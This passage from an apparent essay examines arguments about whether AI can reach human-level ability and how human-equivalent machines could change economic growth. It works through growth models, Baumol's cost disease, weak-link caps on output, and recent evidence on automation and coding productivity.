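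Evolution most directly contradicts the premise that intelligence has to come from a predictive model. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any model of the brain, so intelligence, unlike a perpetual motion machine, is known to exist. Landgrebe and Smith also reject artificial evolution, on the ground that it too would require modelling complex systems. Yet farmers bred good sheepdogs for centuries by keeping the dogs that herded well, with no theory of how a dog's mind works. Training a network is closer to breeding than to writing down equations for the brain.

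Landgrebe and Smith have also had to change their argument. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argued that artificial general intelligence is impossible because human dialogue cannot be modelled mathematically, and so no program can emulate it. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to such programs. One can still argue that this is not dialogue in the full sense, but the distinction may not matter to an employer staffing a help desk.

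The 2026 article instead disputes the evidence that AI is becoming more capable, and some of its criticisms are valid. Test questions leak into training data, which inflates scores, often by an unknown amount. But one of the article's main pieces of evidence is weaker than it looks. OpenAI audited 138 programming problems that a strong model kept failing and found material flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Those flaws included tests that rejected correct solutions, which would make a model look less capable than it is.

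Landgrebe and Smith do identify a real weakness of learning from the past. A system trained on last year's cases may fail on next year's, sometimes without warning, and good average performance is little reassurance where one failure could be ruinous. A firm would have to keep checking and retraining its machines. People also fail when the world changes, so this weakness is a reason to compare machines with people job by job.

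### A proof about learning from data

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make the most precise objection in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They grant that thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that a program with human abilities could exist. But they set out to prove that nobody could find such a program by machine learning in any realistic amount of time.

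They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who enjoys perfect conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, where each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

Pr[A(s) is human-like] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

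Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of those a person might show in situation s, and n measures how long a description of a situation can be. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 would be human-like, guessing succeeds 1 percent of the time, and Dr. Ingenia has to beat that by only a small margin, ε(n). The margin may shrink as descriptions get longer, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Her method doesn't have to work every time, but its chance of success is subject to the same limit.

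The theorem is that no efficient method can do this, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. At n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2^n needs about 10^30.

The proof turns Dr. Ingenia's method into a solution for a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody supplies pairs (x, y), where y is a single bit, and promises that either a short, fast program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Dr. Ingenia's method could be used to solve it by treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, then testing the resulting program on fresh pairs. If the program beats a coin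 toss, a perfect program exists. If repeated attempts all fail, almost certainly none does. So an efficient way of learning human behaviour would also solve an NP-hard problem efficiently.

This is a contradiction only if no efficient method, even one that makes random choices, can solve NP-hard problems. Nearly all specialists believe that none can, but nobody has proved it. Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that scaling up to situations of real-world complexity must take an astronomical amount of time and data. NP-hardness alone does not imply that claim.

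The bigger problem is with how the proof uses D, which begins as the distribution of human behaviour but becomes any distribution that a computer can sample quickly (Guerzhoy, 2024, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*). The pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance therefore need not resemble anything a person would do. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on those pairs, in which case there is no contradiction. The proof establishes only that no efficient method learns *every* such pattern, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s.

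To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With no other change, the proof would imply that no machine can feasibly learn to label the photographs, yet neural networks were doing so by 2012. The same kind of substitution would imply that no machine can feasibly learn to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than mid-grey.

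Real photographs have structure, such as edges that form shapes, and the networks that succeeded in 2012 had a design suited to it. Human behaviour is structured too. For example, almost all the moves in a record of people's chess games are legal. Somebody could try to defend the theorem by finding a part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as the worst case, perhaps the part where people carry out complicated algorithms. But people do that with pen and paper, and their written steps could be included in the data. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that learning human behaviour is infeasible, not that it is feasible.

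Children also pose a problem for the theorem, because they learn to behave like people in under twenty years, from a modest and messy sample of what other people do. They start with a brain that evolution has suited to the task, which fits Guerzhoy's point that the right starting assumptions can make a problem manageable even when it is hopeless in general. But evolution took a very long time to find those assumptions, so its success does not show that engineers will find them soon, or that present methods already have them.

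Another objection is economic, since Dr. Ingenia has to imitate people, whereas an employer wants the work done. A pocket calculator does not reproduce a human clerk's slowness or mistakes, but it replaced much of the arithmetic clerks did. Even a valid proof that machines cannot learn to behave like people would leave open whether they could do people's jobs in some other way.

Customers sometimes want a service because a person provides it. A machine would not meet that demand, even if it matched the person's performance in every detail.

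## Why growth speeds up when capital can replace labour

Suppose that engineers build a human-equivalent machine and sell it for c dollars. To isolate the effect of the machine itself, suppose also that technology then stands still, so that nobody invents anything more and the price never changes. In the Cobb-Douglas function, the machines count as extra workers:

Y = A K^a (L + M)^(1−a)

L is the number of human workers, M is the number of machines doing a worker's job, and K is ordinary capital such as buildings and tools. The total value of capital is W = K + cM, where c is the value of one machine. Trammell and Korinek start from essentially the same set-up.

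### From the price of a machine to the growth rate

Consider first an economy that runs on machines alone, so that L is zero. Its owners have to decide how much of W to put into ordinary capital and how much into machines. Another dollar of ordinary capital adds aY/K to output. Another dollar spent on machines buys 1/c of a machine, which adds (1−a)Y/(cM). As long as one of these is larger, the owners gain by moving money towards it, so the best split is the one that makes them equal:

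K = aW and M = (1−a)W/c

If a is one third, a third of the capital goes into buildings and tools and two thirds into machines that use them. Putting these values back into the production function gives

Y = BW, where B = A a^a ((1−a)/c)^(1−a)

B is the output that a dollar of capital yields in a year. With saving and depreciation rates s and d as before, capital grows each year by sBW − dW. Dividing by W gives the growth rate of both capital and output:

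growth = sB − d

Population does not appear in this formula, and growth does not slow over time. Adding equipment brings diminishing returns when the number of workers is fixed, but here machines can also do the workers' jobs, so the supply of labour can grow along with the equipment.

If people work too, output is B(W + cL), as long as machines are cheap enough for anyone to buy them. Each person then produces as much as c dollars' worth of machines, but nobody had to pay for that capacity. People's work adds substantially to output at first, but cL stays constant while W grows, so the growth rate approaches sB − d.

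As an example, suppose an economy has $150,000 of output and $450,000 of capital per worker, and a is one third, which implies that A is about 1,957. People invest 25 percent of output, and 6 percent of capital wears out each year. Only the price of the machine remains to be chosen.

| Price of a human-equivalent machine | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth on machines alone |
|---|---|---|
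| $500,000 | $0.16 | −2% |
| $283,000 | $0.24 | 0% |
| $100,000 | $0.48 | 6% |
| $50,000 | $0.76 | 13% |
| $19,000 | $1.45 | 30% |
| $10,000 | $2.23 | 50% |

At a price of $500,000, a dollar of capital yields 16 cents of output a year. People invest a quarter of that, or about 4 cents, while 6 cents of capital wears out, so an economy of machines alone would slowly shrink. Investment would match wear at a price of about $280,000. Below that, growth picks up quickly, because cutting the price to a tenth multiplies yearly output per dollar of capital (B) by 4.6.

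An economy with $500,000 machines would not shrink, since people would still be working in it. Firms would buy some of the machines because, by the rule given earlier, a machine is worth buying when it costs less than twice the capital per worker, or $900,000 in this case. But the gain would be modest. Once firms had rearranged their capital, output per worker would rise by 4 percent, to about $156,000. It would then climb to about $261,000 and stop, compared with $177,000 if nobody had invented the machine.

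So a machine can be possible, and even worth buying, without changing growth much. Better technology eventually changes this by raising B, even if the machine's price never falls. If A improved by 1.33 percent a year, as in the earlier example, the $500,000 machine would reach break-even in about 29 years.

How long the machines last matters nearly as much as what they cost. The example assumes they wear out at the same 6 percent a year as everything else, whereas Trammell and Patel's figure for GPUs was 30 percent. If the $50,000 machines wore out that fast, the economy would shrink by about 3 percent a year instead of growing by 13 percent. Owners could do better by holding fewer machines and more ordinary capital, but growth would still be only about 1 percent. The example also leaves out electricity and repairs.

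### The linear growth model

An economy in which output is proportional to capital follows the linear growth model. Textbooks call it the AK model because they write Y = AK where this example has Y = BW. The economists Aghion and Howitt write in their textbook that long-run growth in this model depends on thrift and on how efficiently the economy uses its resources. A higher saving rate raises growth permanently, rather than only for a while as in the Solow model. With the $50,000 machine, investing 35 percent of output instead of 25 percent would raise growth from 13 percent a year to 21 percent.

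The idea is older than Solow's model. Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar built theories in the 1930s and 1940s in which output was proportional to capital. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, recalls the objection that if a country could grow faster forever just by investing more, it would be hard to explain why so few poor countries had done it. In these theories output also required a certain amount of labour, so investing more could keep growth higher only where there were spare workers to run the new equipment. Machines that could do all human work would remove that limit, so the theories could describe a fully automated economy well even though they don't fit past economies.

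If technology keeps improving after full substitution, growth speeds up. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second, which is faster than ordinary progress would deliver. With the $50,000 machine, investment adds 19 percent to the capital stock each year before depreciation. If A improved by 1 percent a year, that rate would take about 70 years to double to 38 percent. A falling machine price, c, would raise the rate sooner, since each halving of c raises B by 59 percent.

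People would also have to keep investing. With the $50,000 machine, replacing what wears out would take about 8 percent of output, and any investment above that would produce growth. Trammell and Korinek note that a higher return on capital could make people save either more or less. Income would also shift from people who live on wages to people who live on capital, who tend to save more of it. But other economists have studied cases in which retirees own most of the capital, and retirees may prefer to spend it.

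Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, examine how an economy would pay for the transition. At first, workers' savings pay for some of the new machines. If the machines reduce workers' income too quickly, workers will save less, and automation could stall for lack of funding. Edhan and Hellman define "breakaway" as the point at which saving out of the income from capital and machines is enough to keep automation going. The formula sB − d assumes that the economy has already reached that point.

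### Hanson's estimate

In the example, growth comes entirely from building more machines at a fixed price. Hanson's 2001 paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, assumes instead that the price falls. He divides the economy's inputs into labour, computers and all other capital. Machine workers cost the same as computers, and that price halves every two years. People do all the labour until machine workers are cheap enough to use, and investors can then build as many as they want.

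Hanson gives labour a weight of 0.25 in output, computers 0.02 and other capital 0.5. These add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70 percent. In steady growth, output grows at the rate

(g + xn + yp)/(1 − 0.5 − y)

where g is the growth of general technology, n is population growth and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. The weights x and y belong to human labour and to computers. Hanson sets g at 1 percent and n at 1.5 percent, and a price that halves every two years makes p about 35 percent.

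Before machine workers arrive, x is 0.25 and y is 0.02, which gives growth of 4.3 percent a year. Afterwards, computers take over labour's weight, so x falls to zero and y rises to 0.27, and growth rises to 45 percent. The world economy would then double every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Hanson also tries a version in which some jobs stay exclusively human and keep a weight of 0.05. The economy then doubles every 27 months, growing about 31 percent a year.

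Hanson calls these estimates conservative, and in two respects they are. He assumes diminishing returns to all inputs together, and he does not let faster growth speed up research. But he also assumes that capital never wears out and that new machines can be used as soon as they are paid for, which makes the estimates less conservative.

The result also depends almost entirely on how fast computer prices fall. If they stopped falling once machine workers had taken over, the same formula would give growth of 4.3 percent, no faster than before. If they halved every four years instead of every two, growth would be about 25 percent. Hanson's machine worker is also, in effect, a computer, and nobody expects the price of motors and metal to halve every two years. So his model is good evidence that cheap, rapidly improving machine labour would transform growth, but little evidence about machines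 whose price has levelled off.

Such models can be very sensitive to small changes in their inputs. In another variant, Hanson lets technology improve with experience, so that the more the economy produces, the better it gets at producing. He chooses the numbers to match the original doubling time of 16 years. Moving human labour's weight from 0.25 to 0.241 then cuts the doubling time to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth keeps accelerating and never settles at a steady rate. A change that small would be hard to detect in economic data, so the exact figures from this version are not very reliable.

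### Erdil and Besiroglu's review

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, weigh the overall case for explosive growth. They count growth as explosive if world output in some year is more than 30 percent above its highest level in any earlier year, so merely recovering from a disaster does not qualify.

There are three arguments for expecting explosive growth. The first is that machine workers could also do research, which would raise productivity and so provide the money for more machines. The second is that the number of machine workers could grow very fast even if technology stood still. The third is that automating most tasks in a short time could cause a huge one-off jump in output. For instance, if output rose a hundredfold in less than about 18 years, growth would average more than 30 percent a year.

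The second reason is the argument of the worked example with slightly different numbers. Erdil and Besiroglu give labour a weight of 0.7 and ignore depreciation. They find that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if a machine worker costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

If people invest 25 percent of output, the limit is about $21,000, close to the $19,000 in the table. The agreement suggests that the algebra is right, but both results come from the same kind of model.

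Erdil and Besiroglu use Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 operations a second for matching a human brain. They estimate that this much computing costs about $15,000, so investing 20 percent of output would be enough. That price looks too low on their own assumptions. They start from a $30,000 chip that performs 1.6 × 10^15 operations a second in practice and uses another $30,000 of electricity over three years. One brain's worth of computing would therefore cost about $19,000 for the chip alone, or $37,500 with the electricity. At the higher figure, people would have to invest 38 percent of output.

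The other uncertainties are larger. If matching a brain takes 10^16 operations a second, Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 hardware prices. If chips wear out at 30 percent a year, they calculate that the investment rate would have to double to 40 percent. The estimate also excludes robot bodies, and an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding cost around $100,000. But the price of computing has been halving about every two and a half years, and better software could do the same work with fewer operations. A machine worker could therefore be too expensive for explosive growth when it first appears but cheap enough ten years later.

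Erdil and Besiroglu then go through nine objections and judge how likely each one is to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Governments restrict the training or use of AI | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or another input cannot expand fast enough | 10–33% |
| Automation takes many decades | 10–33% |
| AI systems do not reliably do what people intend | 10–33% |
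| Official statistics fail to record the growth | 10–33% |
| Research turns out to be harder than expected | 1–10% |
| Customers insist on goods and services from humans | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% |
| Output runs into the limits of physics | 1–10% |

On regulation, Erdil and Besiroglu point to England's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, the law restricted the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints. They expect the rewards from AI, and the temptation to evade controls, to be greater. This evidence is suggestive but not very strong, because England was trying to stop other countries from using its machines, whereas a government that wanted to slow automation could start with firms at home.

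The objection that slow automation would prevent explosive growth rests partly on arithmetic. A 10,000-fold rise in output, spread evenly over 80 years, is growth of only about 12 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that automation would take so long, and they think the last tasks to be automated would bring the largest gains.

The simplest objection is that electricity, cars and computers all changed how people live, yet growth per person in rich countries stayed at about 2 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that this is a good reason to doubt that most inventions, including fusion power, would cause explosive growth. They reply that none of those earlier technologies turned labour into an input that can be accumulated. The reply is fair, but it applies only to machines that replace labour nearly completely, and an AI system that helps people work faster is more like electricity.

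Erdil and Besiroglu consider each of the nine objections unlikely to succeed, but the chance that at least one succeeds can still be substantial. If the objections were independent, the chance that none succeeds would be between 9 and 57 percent, depending on where each objection's true probability lies within its range. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are not independent. For example, if large numbers of machine workers turn out to be very good at solving problems, they would probably find ways around several bottlenecks at once. This correlation makes it more likely both that all the objections fail and that several succeed.

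They conclude that, if AI can do nearly all human work, explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", which they define as a probability of 33 to 66 percent. They consider anything below 20 percent unreasonably low, but warn against high confidence either way because the models have never been tested in conditions like these. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the review, puts the odds at perhaps slightly better than even.

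The review is less clear about what the odds refer to. Its introduction gives about even odds that widespread automation *and* explosive growth both happen by 2100. Its conclusion gives about the same odds for explosive growth, assuming the automation happens. Both can be right only if such automation this century is close to certain, and the review does not argue that it is. Its arguments support only the conclusion's version.

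### The knife-edge objection

The economist Samuel Hammond replied to the review in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). He expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but only for a time, and he struggles to imagine growth staying at 30 percent a year. His main objection is that the linear model gives steady growth only if output is exactly proportional to capital, which economists call a knife-edge condition. Suppose output instead rises with W^h. If h is slightly below 1, diminishing returns come back and growth eventually stops. If h is slightly above 1, growth accelerates until output becomes infinite at a finite date.

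Solow had made the same complaint in 1994 about the growth models then in fashion. In his example h was 1.05, so 20 percent more capital would produce about 21 percent more output, a difference from proportionality that might not show up in the data. If a country's capital is worth about one year's output and it invests a tenth of its output, the formula gives infinite output in about 200 years. Solow wrote that "you would have to believe in the tooth fairy" to expect exactly constant returns, which he argued were the only way to avoid such absurd results.

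But Solow was writing about economies with human workers, where there is no particular reason to expect constant returns to capital alone. Human-equivalent machines give us a reason. Suppose a factory has buildings, tools and machine workers, and somebody builds an identical factory next door. The second factory should produce as much as the first, so doubling the capital doubles the output and h equals 1. The designs don't need to be doubled, because both factories can use the same ones.

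Economists knew this as the replication argument long before anyone applied it to AI. *What Assumptions Matter for Growth Theory?* (Vollrath, 2015) explains that Paul Romer used it to argue for constant returns to "rival" inputs, which only one user can use at a time, such as a lathe but not its blueprint. In an ordinary economy, the argument does not make returns to capital constant, because workers are rival inputs that investment cannot copy. Full substitution removes this obstacle, because investment can then copy what workers do.

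The replication argument fails if even one rival input cannot be copied. Land is the obvious example, since a copied factory needs its own site. But if that input has a small weight in output, growth slows only gradually. In the earlier example of the $50,000 machine, if land has a weight of 5 percent in output, so that h is 0.95, growth starts at 13 percent a year. It is still 11 percent after capital has grown tenfold, and between 7 and 8 percent after it has grown a thousandfold. Growth does eventually stop, as Hammond says, but only when capital is about 11 billion times its original level, and some other limit would certainly have intervened by then.

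The objection is much more serious if land has a larger weight. If that weight is 20 percent, growth falls to 6 percent by the time capital has grown tenfold and stops when capital is about 325 times its original level. So the weight matters far more than whether h is exactly 1. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income at under 5 percent today. They calculate that, with steadily improving technology, a 5 percent land share would still allow long-run growth more than ten times as fast as before automation. At the 1.33 percent rate of technological progress used earlier, that is about 27 percent a year instead of 2. This assumes that land's share stays at 5 percent, but the share would rise if other inputs could not easily replace land.

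The weights in Hanson's model add up to 0.77, so it is not on the knife edge, but it still produces growth of 45 percent because computers keep getting cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth can accelerate with h as low as 0.68 if machines also do the research. Hammond doubts that research would keep producing gains at the rate this requires, which is a better objection than the knife edge.

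Hammond also argues that extra workers eventually add very little, and gives Qatar as an example. He says its almost unlimited supply of migrant workers has made each additional one worth little to employers. The same would happen to machine workers if owners kept adding them without adding buildings and tools. But in the derivation above, owners divide every new dollar between machines and ordinary capital, so each new machine has as much to work with as the last.

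Hammond's point about demand is harder to answer. The second factory may make as many pizzas as the first, but people will not keep wanting twice as many. He thinks even the very rich soon run out of useful ways to consume more. At 13 percent growth a year, output would be about 450 times as large after 50 years, and few people could want 450 times as much of what they buy now. Machines could make different or better things instead, but that takes new ideas as well as more copies of existing factories.

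Erdil and Besiroglu concede that extra growth could be harder to achieve when it has to raise each person's consumption instead of supplying more people. But they argue that output could grow a great deal before this became a problem. In most countries, raising everyone to the living standard of the wealthiest residents would multiply output many times over, and with enough resources it would require no new technology. It is therefore plausible that demand would not prevent a period of explosive growth, though it might not keep up indefinitely.

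Replication can also fail because of rules and institutions. A new factory may need a permit, and the permit office does not double in size when the number of factories doubles. If a human official has to sign each permit, the economy has not reached full substitution, and doubling everything else will not double output.

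## Why a few hard tasks could hold growth down

Machines might take over nearly every task but leave a few to people, such as signing factory permits, and total output could then depend on those few tasks. Economists who doubt that AI will bring explosive growth often have something like this in mind, and the reasoning is older than AI.

### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slower-improving industries take up more of it. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

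Suppose 100 people make shirts and cut hair. Each can produce one shirt or one haircut an hour, and customers want equal numbers of the two whatever they cost. Fifty people make shirts, 50 cut hair, and the economy produces 50 of each an hour. A new machine then lets each worker make ten shirts an hour. About nine people can now make all the shirts while the other 91 cut hair, and the economy produces about 91 of each. Output has risen by 82 percent, even though productivity in half the economy rose tenfold. If shirts took no work at all, all 100 people would cut hair and output would be double its original level, which is the most that progress in shirt-making alone could achieve.

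After the invention, barbers are as good at their work as before, but a haircut costs ten shirts instead of one. Barbers could otherwise earn more by making shirts, so customers have to pay them enough to keep cutting hair. This rise in the relative price of haircuts is called the "cost disease". Haircuts' share of all spending rises from half to 91 percent.

The result depends on customers being unwilling to replace haircuts with shirts, which means an elasticity of substitution below 1. Computers are a useful test because no other product has improved so much. Jones and Tonetti note that a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. An elasticity below 1 would produce such a fall, at least for computers that still needed people to do the rest of the work.

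### A cap on output

Aghion and colleagues apply Baumol's idea to automation by changing Zeira's model so that the tasks are poor substitutes for each other. With an elasticity of 0.5 and tasks of equal weight, output is

Y = 1 / (the average of 1/x over all tasks)

where x is the amount of each task that gets done. Choose units so that people start by doing one unit of every task, which makes output 1. Now let machines do a share b of the tasks, at no cost and in unlimited amounts. For those tasks, 1/x is zero.

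If the displaced workers stay idle, or can't do any other work, people still do one unit of each remaining task. The average of 1/x is then 1 − b, so output is

Y = 1/(1 − b)

If all the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks instead, each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − b) times as many workers as before. The average of 1/x falls to (1 − b) × (1 − b), and output is

Y = 1/(1 − b)^2

| Share of tasks that machines do | Highest output if workers stay put | Highest output if workers move | Years of 30 percent growth needed to reach the higher figure |
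|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 5 |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 18 |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 35 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | 53 |
| 100% | no cap | no cap | no end |

When machines do 99 percent of tasks, output can rise ten-thousandfold, but after that it can grow only as fast as people improve at the last 1 percent. If machines do every task, that limit disappears and the linear growth model applies.

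In practice, machines would have limited capacity, so output would approach the cap gradually. Let M be the amount of work the machines can do, as a multiple of what the whole human workforce can do. Once M is large enough for machines to take over their full share of tasks, output is

Y = 1 / (b^2/M + (1 − b)^2)

Suppose b = 0.9 and M grows by 30 percent a year. When machines can do ten times as much work as people, output is 11 times its old level and grows by about 26 percent over the next year. When they can do a hundred times as much, output is 55 times its old level and grows by 12 percent. At a thousand times, output is 93 times its old level and grows by less than 2 percent. This slowdown takes about 18 years.

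It could be hard to tell in advance whether an economy was heading for a cap. As long as machines can do less than about a hundred times as much work as people, an economy in which they can do 99 percent of tasks produces exactly as much as one in which they can do everything, because there are enough people to do the last 1 percent. But when machines can do 10,000 times as much work as people, the economy with 99 percent automation produces only half as much as the other, and its growth is fading. An economy could therefore grow explosively for a long time while it still had weak links, so such growth would not show that they had gone.

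The caps are lower if tasks are harder to substitute for one another. Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. With 90 percent of tasks automated, output could then rise about 27-fold if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, but only 2.7-fold if they don't. At 99 percent, the figures are about 720 and 7. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and caring overnight for a confused patient with dementia. An accountant could not do most of these jobs next week, but many people could learn one over several years.

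Jones and Tonetti also calculate how much today's output would rise if machines did certain kinds of work with infinite productivity. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1 percent at 0.3. They estimate that all cognitive work accounts for about a third of output. Making it unlimited and free would raise output by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3.

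This last figure is surprisingly small, partly because the calculation doesn't move the displaced workers into other work. Suppose physical work accounts for another third of output, and everyone who did cognitive work moves into it and does it equally well. The supply of physical work doubles, and the same formula gives a gain of 48 percent. That is still modest for a calculation that assumes infinite productivity in a third of the economy, but it leaves out the extra machines and buildings that the higher output could pay for, and any discoveries that the unlimited cognitive work produced.

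### When the remaining share keeps shrinking

A cap stays in place only while b stays the same. Aghion and colleagues also study an economy in which people automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so b keeps rising towards 1 but never reaches it. Growth in this economy can be steady. With an elasticity of 0.5, output per worker eventually grows at about twice the fraction automated each year, so automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year produces growth of about 2 percent. Machines would do 90 percent of tasks after about 230 years and 99 percent after about 460, with growth still at about 2 percent.

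Capital's share of income also stabilises. Automating more tasks raises it, while the falling price of machine-made goods lowers it. In Aghion and colleagues' example, it levels off at about a third, and workers still earn two thirds of all income while doing an ever smaller share of the tasks. The model therefore fits two centuries of mechanisation with steady growth, which Zeira's simpler version did not.

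Under the same formula, people would have to automate about an eighth of the remaining tasks every year for the economy to grow 30 percent a year. Each year's eighth is a smaller share of the whole economy than the last, but its tasks are probably harder. Aghion and colleagues choose a path for automation and work out the consequences. They don't explain what would keep the pace constant, and they say economists don't yet know enough to predict the path.

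*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) offers one reason why the pace might fall. In its model, machines learn tasks from data, and automation advances by roughly equal amounts each time the elapsed time doubles, so a step that took from year 10 to year 20 would be followed by one that lasted until year 40. People keep a long tail of tasks. Letting machines apply data from one task to another speeds up the early stages but not the long-run pace. If the share of tasks left to people fell in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years since the start, the weak-link formula would give growth of about 2/t, which is 10 percent in year 20 and 2 percent in year 100. This result is theoretical and covers only one way of learning. Machines might also acquire skills through simulation or reasoning, with little data from the task itself.

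### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how quickly machines have taken over tasks and how much this has contributed to growth. They warn that the numbers in their March 2026 draft may change. The draft uses official data for American private business from 1950 to 2023 and agriculture from 1950 to 2021. It also covers computers, motor vehicles, retail and software from 1987 to 2017.

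They want to explain total factor productivity, the part of output growth that increases in capital and labour do not account for. In their model it grows at the rate

h + s × (m − p)

Here p is how fast people improve at their tasks, m is how fast machines improve at theirs, and s is capital's share of income. The term h is p plus any general progress that helps people and machines alike. In private business, total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year and s averaged 0.35. The values of h and the gap m − p are still unknown.

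Automation makes labour look more productive even if no worker improves, because people can concentrate on fewer tasks. Jones and Tonetti use this fact to find h. They estimate that machines took on 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. At an elasticity of 0.3, this would raise labour's measured productivity by 2.4 percent a year. The actual increase, adjusted for labour's share of income, was 2.3 percent. So h was about −0.1 percent, and people seem to have hardly improved at the tasks they kept. For overall growth to be 1.2 percent, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

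Across the sectors, the gap ranges from 3.2 points in agriculture to 9.5 in computers. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as minimums because they assume that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour as the average task people still do. They defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, while walking and seeing are easy for people and hard for machines. Work that people do slowly therefore tends to be automated first.

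In the model, firms switch a task from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had stayed confined to the tasks they did in 1950, private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity since then. Improvements in those machines would not have helped much, because the tasks still done by people would have held output back.

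The weakest part of the study is its 1.7 percent estimate of the rate at which machines took over tasks. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. For private business, the estimated share rose from a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improved shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1 in private business, and becomes negative in software. Jones and Tonetti report this and plan to repeat the exercise many times. Until they do, the claim that machines improved at least 3 points a year faster than people depends heavily on one AI system's estimates of how people worked decades ago.

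Their projections build on these estimates and add research to the model, so that automation helps to produce new ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at the private-business rate, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. The projections are almost the same for about 75 years whether machines eventually do everything, people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero. In that last case, growth eventually approaches 19 percent a year, but extremely slowly.

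If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry did, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and is close to 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless humans must always do some tasks. This scenario starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate, so it is more useful as an illustration of a fast transition than as a forecast.

The projections also change with the measurements. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti put the gap at 5 points or more and the extra income in 2060 at 19 percent. Both drafts imply a slow acceleration if AI resembles earlier automation, but past data cannot show whether it will. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) concludes that growth will not accelerate much until machines take over the vast majority of the weak links.

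Weak links also make failures damaging. *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (Neely, 2026) cites a recent working paper by Jones and Tonetti on tasks worth 1 percent of output. Making those tasks ten times as productive raises output by less than 1 percent, but making them ten times less productive cuts it by 68 percent at first. The loss depends on the elasticity. The weak-link formula gives 68 percent at an elasticity of 0.2, 39 percent at 0.3 and 8 percent at 0.5, which is still much larger than the gain. A firm therefore has good reason to keep people on an essential task until the machine is very reliable, even if the machine is already faster and cheaper on an average day.

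### Code and finished software

Programming is a good place to look for weak links because AI has greatly sped up one step of the work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They measured coding activity by counting commits, which are saved changes to a project. Tools that autocomplete code raised activity by 40 percent. The total increase was 140 percent with interactive coding agents and 180 percent with agents that work on their own.

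Much less of this reached users. MIT Sloan reports that the number of projects rose by 50 percent, but the number of releases rose by only 30 percent. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which is very low.

To see roughly what such a low number could mean, suppose a release needs both code and human work such as review and testing, with an elasticity of 0.25 between them. If 180 percent more code raises releases by 30 percent, the weak-link formula implies that unlimited code would raise them by only 33 percent. Developers would already have nearly all the benefit of faster coding alone.

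The evidence fits the weak-link argument well, but other explanations could account for part of it. Programmers who use agents may save smaller changes more often, so commits may overstate how much useful code they write. Each release may also contain more than it used to, or releases may take time to catch up with the extra code. Flat usage may mean that people have no more hours to spend on apps, which would make demand the limit, rather than a slow step in production. The study also doesn't show that review and testing must stay slow. If AI takes over those steps, releases could rise quickly.

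### Linked tasks

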